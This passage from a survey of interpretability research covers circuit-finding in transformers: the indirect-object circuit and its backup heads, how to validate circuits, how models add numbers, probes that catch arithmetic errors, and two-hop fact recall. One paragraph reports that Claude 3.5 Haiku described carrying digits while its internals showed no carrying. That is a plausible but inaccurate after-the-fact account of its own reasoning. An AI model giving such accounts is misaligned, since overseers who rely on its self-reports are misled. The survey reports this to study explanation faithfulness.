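P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The induction heads contribute to this position signal instead of copying the next word, so knowing that a head is an induction head isn't enough to know what it does in a particular circuit.

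Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model rejects whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, which shows that the added sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers admit that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on these prompts.

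### Backup heads and three tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads contributed more after the ablation, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as backup name movers. Four behaved much like the originals, while the others had more varied attention patterns. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, may have encouraged this redundancy, but the researchers did not test this.

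Because such backups can hide a head's importance, Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways.

*Faithfulness.* The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference when every head outside it was held at its average activation and the MLP layers were left in place. The model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

*Completeness.* A complete circuit should behave like the full model even after the same heads have been ablated from both. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the score is

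|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. A good circuit keeps this near 0 for every K. It did so when the researchers chose K at random or removed one kind of head at a time. When they searched for the worst K, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Something important was therefore missing.

*Minimality* means that every head matters in at least some setting. Removing any one of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, once a suitable set of other heads had been removed. This threshold is low, and some of the heads contribute very little.

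Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and kept only some of the others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. Removing heads at random was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A researcher who reported only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the backup heads.

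### The same components for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested two further properties of circuits, consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if it contains mostly the same components on different examples of a task. It is specific if it matters more for its own task than for others.

They studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored components using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the gradient method described earlier, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons.

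| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger components were consistent across examples but barely specific to the task. Ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage as ablating the right one. The neurons were specific but varied greatly from example to example. In a preliminary test on one model, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

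Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Almost any prediction may require these shared components.

This matters for the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs alone. Li and Subramani did not test that circuit, and their low specificity score doesn't show that name movers also do addition. Their neuron results even fit the older account, since ablating the IOI neurons left accuracy on IOI unchanged, as one would expect if attention heads do most of the computation for the task.

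In this experiment, switching to a second attribution method changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. For the same task, the two methods shared only 23% of the components that either one found. With the first method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### Many circuits that give "Mary"

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a model has many valid circuits for one task, so two methods could find different circuits without either being wrong. They searched GPT-2 small for standalone circuits, which they call sheaves. A standalone circuit must do the task with every other connection set to zero, which is a stricter test than leaving average or corrupted activations in place. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

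They found two circuits that always ranked the right name higher on IOI. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, each about 4% of the total. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, which is close to what chance would produce. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections in total and had just 11 in common. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points still had only 20 connections in common.

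Other search methods were also unstable. One produced different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts, and another method did so when they changed the order in which it tested the heads. Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this instability. A large model has so many possible combinations of connections that different subsets will add up to nearly the same result, and small differences don't matter if the model scores the right answer clearly above the alternatives.

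They distinguish the alternative circuits from backup heads, which take over after an ablation. They think the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. That is harder to establish than the circuits' existence, because setting about 96% of a model's connections to zero puts it in a very unusual state. The test of success was also only whether "Mary" scored above "John", which a circuit can pass without reproducing how the full model reaches its answer.

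The smallest example from Chen and colleagues is a chain of three connections that chose correctly 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, then to the output. The head appears to be one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found. In the full model, that head attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit. In the three-connection version, it receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all positions about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the small circuit gets the correct answer from a head that makes that answer less likely in the full model.

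There is also some evidence that the circuits have a common core. The 11 connections shared by all 20 circuits were more than 90% accurate on their own. When the researchers removed the three-connection chain from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to about 52%, close to guessing. When they banned the chain and searched again, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task. They found good circuits again only when they treated sentences with "Mary" first and sentences with "John" first as separate tasks. The results are strong evidence against calling any one list of connections *the* IOI circuit, but weaker evidence that the model computes the answer in many unrelated ways.

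### Better tests and broader claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example that shows why faithfulness can't settle which circuit is correct. Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output for every input, and so does a circuit with only B. Both are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. Intervening on a single component does help. If a researcher sets A to 0, the full system still outputs X through B, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the full system under every such change. Completeness tests for this match, so it deserves more weight than it usually gets.

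In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits do the same job. They used an induction task in which a model must continue A B C D … A B C with D, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, mostly because of the search used to find them. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

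To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. Many studies also keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search rejected. The researchers found that this flaw raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

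The reassuring result doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different but defensible choices of method produced circuits that were not interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of pre-trained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If that pattern is general, it makes failures harder to study, since a model may well have lower confidence where it goes wrong than on an easy sentence about Mary and John.

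Researchers can also make claims about the algorithm instead of the components. The claim "the model rejects the repeated name" could be true of several circuits, and researchers can use it to predict the effect of repeating "Mary" without identifying any attention heads. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formal reason to allow some flexibility in how a circuit is described. Unless the circuit has to be minimal, researchers can rewrite its internal variables in another form, or add one that does nothing, without making it less faithful. Finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable. Claims about the algorithm still need evidence from inside the model, because several algorithms can produce the same answers. For IOI, the best such evidence is the experiment that reversed the position signal.

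Someone who wants to edit or monitor a particular attention head needs the same components to appear each time, so a claim about the algorithm is not enough. Swapping in equivalent examples can substantially change a circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes formal guarantees of stability in response.

Researchers also used to test each new method on tasks and scores they chose themselves, a weakness that shared benchmarks address. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark fixes the corrupted prompt for every example and has a private test set, which for IOI contains names absent from the public data.

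MIB also changes how researchers score circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One score is the area under the curve, which rewards methods that find helpful components even at small circuit sizes. The other is the area between the curve and 1, the level at which the circuit matches the full model. This second score also penalises circuits that outperform the full model because they omit components such as the negative name movers.

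On these measures, gradient attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. A second track of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that represents a given concept, and on this track SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved their circuits by combining several methods and by discarding components with unstable effects. Chen and colleagues object that rewarding small circuits still assumes there is one best circuit to find. MIB is more useful for comparing search methods than for determining what a particular circuit means.

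### Can AI agents explain a circuit?

Researchers have to explain even a stable list of components, and in the IOI study this took many hand-designed experiments. AI agents could take over some of this work, but famous circuits are a poor test of whether they can. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked GPT-5 about the IOI circuit. It described the name movers and inhibition heads and listed specific heads without running an experiment, so an agent with the same knowledge could appear to discover heads it already knew about.

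*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 less familiar circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the right explanation is known. A language model agent receives the circuit and some inputs and outputs, and is asked to explain each component and the overall task.

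Their agent, HyVE, examines a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and writes code for an intervention to test the idea. If the test refutes the idea, the agent tries again, with at most three attempts in total. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. Two other models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted.

| Model | Component type correct | Overall task correct | Code runs without error | Quality of test plan (0–2) |
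|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

People scored the test plans on a sample of 17 components. On the same sample, the three proprietary models almost always proposed ideas that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often couldn't run them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its code reliably but often tested only part of what it had proposed. Newer models will presumably make fewer coding errors, but it is less clear that they will design better tests.

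An agent can also give a correct description without testing anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Skipping interventions can work when a circuit has about two components and carries out a simple program, but it would be risky in a large model, where a researcher usually has no known answer to check against.

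The researchers also tried HyVE on a 10-component circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B, which had learned to add through ordinary training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE explained eight components correctly and two partly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, HyVE explained one correctly and got seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its activations were correlated with the answer, even when interventions showed that the component had little effect.

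## Adding two numbers

A model can complete the sentence about Mary and John by finding a name already in the text, but to answer "36+59=" it has to produce a number that isn't there. A model that answers without writing out any steps might have memorised the sum or learned a procedure that works for any two numbers. Researchers have looked for that procedure inside several models and described it in three different ways: as a rotation, as a large collection of narrow rules, and as a pair of estimates that the model combines.

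It is possible to explain completely how a model adds if the model was built for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add many-digit numbers and verified both its algorithm and its circuit, including rare edge cases, with no known failures. None of the accounts of how general-purpose models add meets that standard.

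### Rotating numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They began with how GPT-J represents a single number. They ran the model on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. The vectors had patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so 36 resembled other even numbers and other numbers ending in 6. Another part of the vector grew steadily with the size of the number. The researchers combined the two in one formula, to which they added a period of 100:

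h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, with one full turn every T numbers, and the linear term *a* stretches the circles into a helix. Nine quantities represent a vector of 4,096.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Patching in the right number's real vector raised it by 8.34, and a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

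With numbers on circles, a model can add by rotating, a method that Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm after earlier work on tiny networks. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 sits where 6 does, at 216 degrees, and 59 sits where 9 does, at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The last digit comes out right without any carrying. The other circles work in the same way:

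| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | The answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | a number ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The steadily growing part of the helix can separate 95 from 195.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with the same four periods, and replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

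The gap in the account is the rotation itself. A model can't add angles just by adding vectors, because the cosine of a sum involves products:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 216 and 324 degrees, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs compute something like this, but they couldn't isolate it. They have good evidence for the calculation's inputs and outputs, but much less for the step between them. The helix for the sum fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use other algorithms as well.

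### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and came to a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Using activation patching in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs do most of the remaining computation. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. A probe could read the right answer at the last position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, so they examined the neurons in the later layers. For each operation, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

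They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many neurons showed a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226−68=" it therefore raises the logit of 158, but also those of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out the answer, but their many small contributions together raise its logit well above the others. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, somewhere between an algorithm and a memorised table.

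An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of rule. The researchers then zeroed all the neurons that followed a given rule. On prompts the rule covered, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. A partial loss is what one would expect if several rules support each answer. Zeroing neurons from several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

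Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the 8-billion-parameter model gets some sums wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from a lack of rules for those prompts. However, the neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. The researchers infer that better arithmetic may need changes to training or architecture instead of steering, although the section on closing brackets describes gains from strengthening a model's more reliable components.

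The weak point of this account is that people chose which kinds of rule to look for. A researcher who looks for "the result ends in 5" will find neurons that fit, and may not notice that a wave with a period of 10 would fit them too.

### A rough size and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths that run in parallel:

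1. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the precise path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. Features close to the output combine the two. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

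The rough path doesn't have to be very good. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95.

The two paths would fail in different ways. If the rough path gave 83 instead of 92, the model would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, which is off by ten. If the precise path gave a 6, the model would answer 96, which is close but has the wrong last digit.

GPT-J makes the first kind of mistake far more often. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when it answered wrongly with a number, 45.7% of its answers were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so they checked whether carrying was the problem. If it were, answers that were ten too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to at least ten. They found no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea but doesn't quite rule it out.

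Circles offer a simpler explanation, because numbers ten apart sit at the same point on three of the four. As an illustration, if each circle scored a candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the right answer, the total would be 4.00 for the right answer, 95, 3.81 for both 85 and 105, and only 1.12 for 94. GPT-J's logits did tend to rise and fall with a period of 10. They also tended to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the model was more often ten too low than ten too high.

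Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses its memorised addition table in text that contains no explicit sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where it had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature in the citation with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good causal evidence for the precise path, and suggests that the model learned something more general than how to complete "36+59=".

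When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The attribution graph for its answer of 95 contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training had separately shaped how it adds. This is a single case, and an attribution graph can miss part of a computation, but a plausible explanation after the fact is still weak evidence of how a model reached an answer. Steps that a model writes out before it answers are different, because later tokens can depend on them.

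### Are these three mechanisms or one?

The accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule and also responds to one point on the circle with period 10. Anthropic's researchers regard their two paths as roughly the high-precision and low-precision parts of the rotation method. But some features they found respond to sums that begin with a particular digit, such as 9, and waves don't describe those well.

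*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives more direct evidence of a link. The neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B fall into groups according to the circle they read from and write to. One group computes whether the sum is odd, another computes its remainder after division by 5, and so on. The same neurons are active when the model works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6, and converts 14 back to February. This partly fills the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left for Llama, by showing how neurons that each do a narrow computation could together produce a rotation.

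An experiment could test whether the model adds by rotation or by a set of unrelated rules. A researcher would move the vector for 36 forward by one number on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model rotates, its answer to "36+59=" should change from 95 to 96, and the last digit should also go up by one when 59 is replaced with any other number. If it uses unrelated rules, the change would work for some pairs and not for others. Goodfire ran a similar experiment on the output of layer 18 in Llama, and moving the result along all the circles together changed the month that the model named. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so they call their account incomplete.

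The evidence for a general method is much stronger in a very small model. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, sometimes directly and sometimes through variables, as in "b = 17, b + 19". They withheld about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers in every form, and the model got 99.4% of these unseen pairs right, which it couldn't have done from a memorised table. The same MLP did the addition whether the prompt contained numbers or variables. When the researchers gave this MLP only the processed vectors for two numbers, it was right on 99.94% of all pairs. Each neuron's input was close to a sum of two cosines, one for each number.

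So a set of neurons with simple periodic responses can implement a general algorithm. Addition modulo 59 is an easier case, though, because there is no rough size to estimate. The test is also hard to repeat on a large model, because nobody can be confident that a given two-digit sum was missing from its training text.

### Why the same circles keep appearing

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in models as different as transformers, state-space models and older word vectors. They also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People probably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to make the counts periodic.

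A peak in the Fourier spectrum is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits. Fu and colleagues trained probes to read a number's remainder after division by T from its initial vector, and scored them so that guessing counts as zero:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

They trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. For the last digit (T = 10), the transformer scored 85%. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, was at chance even though it had a larger peak. A peak requires only that the average vector for numbers ending in 5 differs from the average for other endings. If the numbers are scattered widely around those averages, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them. The researchers proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work.

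They then changed the training text to see where the useful structure comes from.

| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random, at its usual frequency | Chance |

The peaks remained after every change. The usable structure required the link between numbers and the words around them, and it improved when several numbers appeared together.

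Models trained only on addition can also develop the circles, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. When each token held three digits and the sums had up to nine digits, every output token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models reliably learned periods of 2, 5 and 10. When the whole sum fitted into one token, the result varied with the training method and the random seed. Models that learned to add in base 15 developed periods of 3, 5 and 15.

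These results don't undermine the helix in GPT-J, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by patching as well as by examining the spectrum. The results give some reason to expect circular number representations in future models trained on human text. It is less certain that those models will also share an algorithm. For example, some models process numbers one digit at a time, so they must need extra steps to combine the digits.

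### Arithmetic and grammar

People with severe damage to their language abilities can sometimes still do arithmetic. To test whether language models also process language and arithmetic separately, Kisako and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Two tasks were calculations such as "2 * 1 + 3", written in digits or in words. Two others required converting the same expressions between digits and words without calculating anything. The rest included school word problems, verb agreement, and finding the structure of a sentence or an expression.

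For each pair of tasks, they took the circuit for one and measured how faithfully it reproduced the model's behaviour on the other. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, with circuits made of the top 2.5% of connections:

| Circuit for | On calculation in digits | On calculation in words | On spelling out an expression | On verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
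| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for calculating with numbers written as digits and as words are nearly interchangeable, so the model does not seem to have a separate method for each notation. Neither circuit is useful for verb agreement.

Other scores fit a clean separation less well. The spelling circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, compared with the calculation circuit's 0.60, although spelling out an expression needs no arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixing the circuit size at 2.5% left the spelling circuit with connections it didn't need. The transfer did shrink when they used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task. The agreement circuit also recovered about a quarter of the behaviour on calculation, while the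 calculation circuits recovered none on agreement.

Their hardest test of the separation was parsing, since deciding which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first is a little like deciding which words belong together in "many students study". But the circuit for parsing expressions scored only 0.14 on parsing sentences and 0.24 on calculation, and the circuit for parsing sentences scored only 0.18 on parsing expressions. The researchers hypothesize that these models may rely on a bag of heuristics instead of working through an expression in the order people learn at school.

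The study used only one method of finding circuits and only English prompts, and its main experiments used only the first token of each answer. Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of the word problems, and Llama 3.1 8B only 11.4%. The search for "Mary" showed that one task may have many working circuits, so a small overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that the model handles the two tasks separately.

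### Detecting a wrong sum

Knowing where a model represents an answer can help to catch its mistakes. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign. They concentrated on the first digit of the answer, where most of the errors were. One probe projected the activations onto a plane and converted the resulting angle into a digit:

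digit = angle × 10 / 2π

It had far fewer parameters than a small neural network but did about as well. An ordinary linear probe failed, as one would expect if the digits lie on a circle.

In the last few layers, the probes could identify the digit the model was about to write about 92% of the time. They could also identify the *correct* digit more than 90% of the time, on a set of sums where the model got half wrong. A probe might do this by adding the numbers itself, so the researchers checked layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both original numbers almost perfectly. If the probes were adding, they should have found the answer there too, but they couldn't until much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer that it sometimes fails to use. This agrees fairly well with the weak contributions that Nikankin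 and colleagues found behind wrong answers in Llama.

Comparing the two readings identified wrong answers with over 90% accuracy, as did training a single probe to predict errors directly. Probes trained on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems that involved only addition, provided the model wrote each step as an equation.

Repairing the errors was harder. The best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The researchers then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the correct ones alone.

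The accuracy figures also come from sets in which about half the answers were wrong, but errors are usually rarer in practice. Llama 3.1 8B got 2% of its sums wrong on two-digit addition. At that error rate, a detector that was right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong answers would raise about five false alarms for every real error.

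## Recalling a fact and combining it with another

When Gemma 2 2B gets a sum wrong, a probe can often find the right digit in its activations. Similarly, a model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono, and still complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" incorrectly. Researchers call this kind of prompt a two-hop question. Lennon, who connects the two facts but isn't named in the question, is the bridge entity. If the model answers without writing Lennon's name first, any reasoning about him is latent, meaning it happens only in the model's activations.

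Researchers want to know whether models take both steps internally, and what goes wrong when a model has both facts but can't combine them.

### Where a model keeps one fact

The usual account of single-fact recall dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject until the model stopped answering "Seattle". They then patched in clean activations to see which ones restored the answer. Activations from MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject, and from later attention layers, at the last token of the prompt, had the strongest effect.

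*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described the steps in between. Early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at "Needle". These additions can't depend on the question, because the words "is in downtown" come later and attention only reaches backwards. Information about the relation, here location, then moves to the last token, where attention heads extract the matching attribute from the vector at "Needle".

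An MLP layer can enrich the incoming vector because it has two matrices. The first detects a feature in the vector, and the second adds stored weights in response. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" as examples of features that a layer might add. The mechanism doesn't require one neuron per feature, since a direction spread over many neurons still passes through both matrices.

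Meng and colleagues also used their result to choose where to edit. They changed the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gave a new answer, and the edits mostly worked. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the strength of the restoration effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Researchers could rewrite a fact even in layers where the first method had found little sign of it, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

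The two experiments measure different things. Restoring an activation shows that it carries the fact during a run. An edit succeeds if the changed weights make "Paris" score higher than "Seattle", and many layers can do that because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The old fact may still be stored in the model but outweighed by the new one.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made an attribution graph of this answer, using a replacement model with 30 million features. After they had grouped similar features, the main path looked like this:

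1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital, whichever one it is.
3. The Texas features and the say-a-capital features together promote "Austin".

There was also a shortcut, a direct connection from the Dallas features to the features for saying "Austin".

The researchers then tested the groups in Claude itself by setting each one to a negative multiple of its normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features and left the say-a-capital features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the say-a-capital features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the say-a-capital features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

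In their best test, they swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed a stronger intervention.

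This is good evidence that the model looks up a capital from an internal representation of the state. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised sentence about Dallas couldn't have produced "Sacramento". The swap is also more informative than suppression alone, because damaging a model can change its answer for many reasons but would rarely produce the capital of the state the researchers had chosen.

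The shortcut makes it harder to say how the model normally gets to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues describe the two-step reasoning as coexisting with shortcut reasoning. In the swap, they pushed the Texas features below zero and chose how strongly to activate the California ones, so the altered path could have outweighed a shortcut that usually contributes a good deal. Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't separate the two paths either, because both start there. A cleaner experiment would set only the Texas features to zero, leave "Dallas" unchanged, and measure how much of Austin's lead over other capitals remained.

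The strength of the shortcut matters for predicting failures. People often mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model might answer this question correctly without being able to combine two facts about an obscure town.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. Two other studies make it less likely that the Dallas example is unrepresentative. Arora and colleagues traced city-to-capital questions through plain neurons, found small sets responsible for the step from city to state, and changed the model's output by steering them. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used puzzles in which the prompt lists pairs of entities, each linked through a third "bridge" entity, and the model has to complete a new pair. The prompt states neither the bridge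 nor the relations. Gemma 2 27B needed more examples than for one-step puzzles but was highly accurate with 20, and it appeared to infer the bridge first.

### When the first answer comes too late

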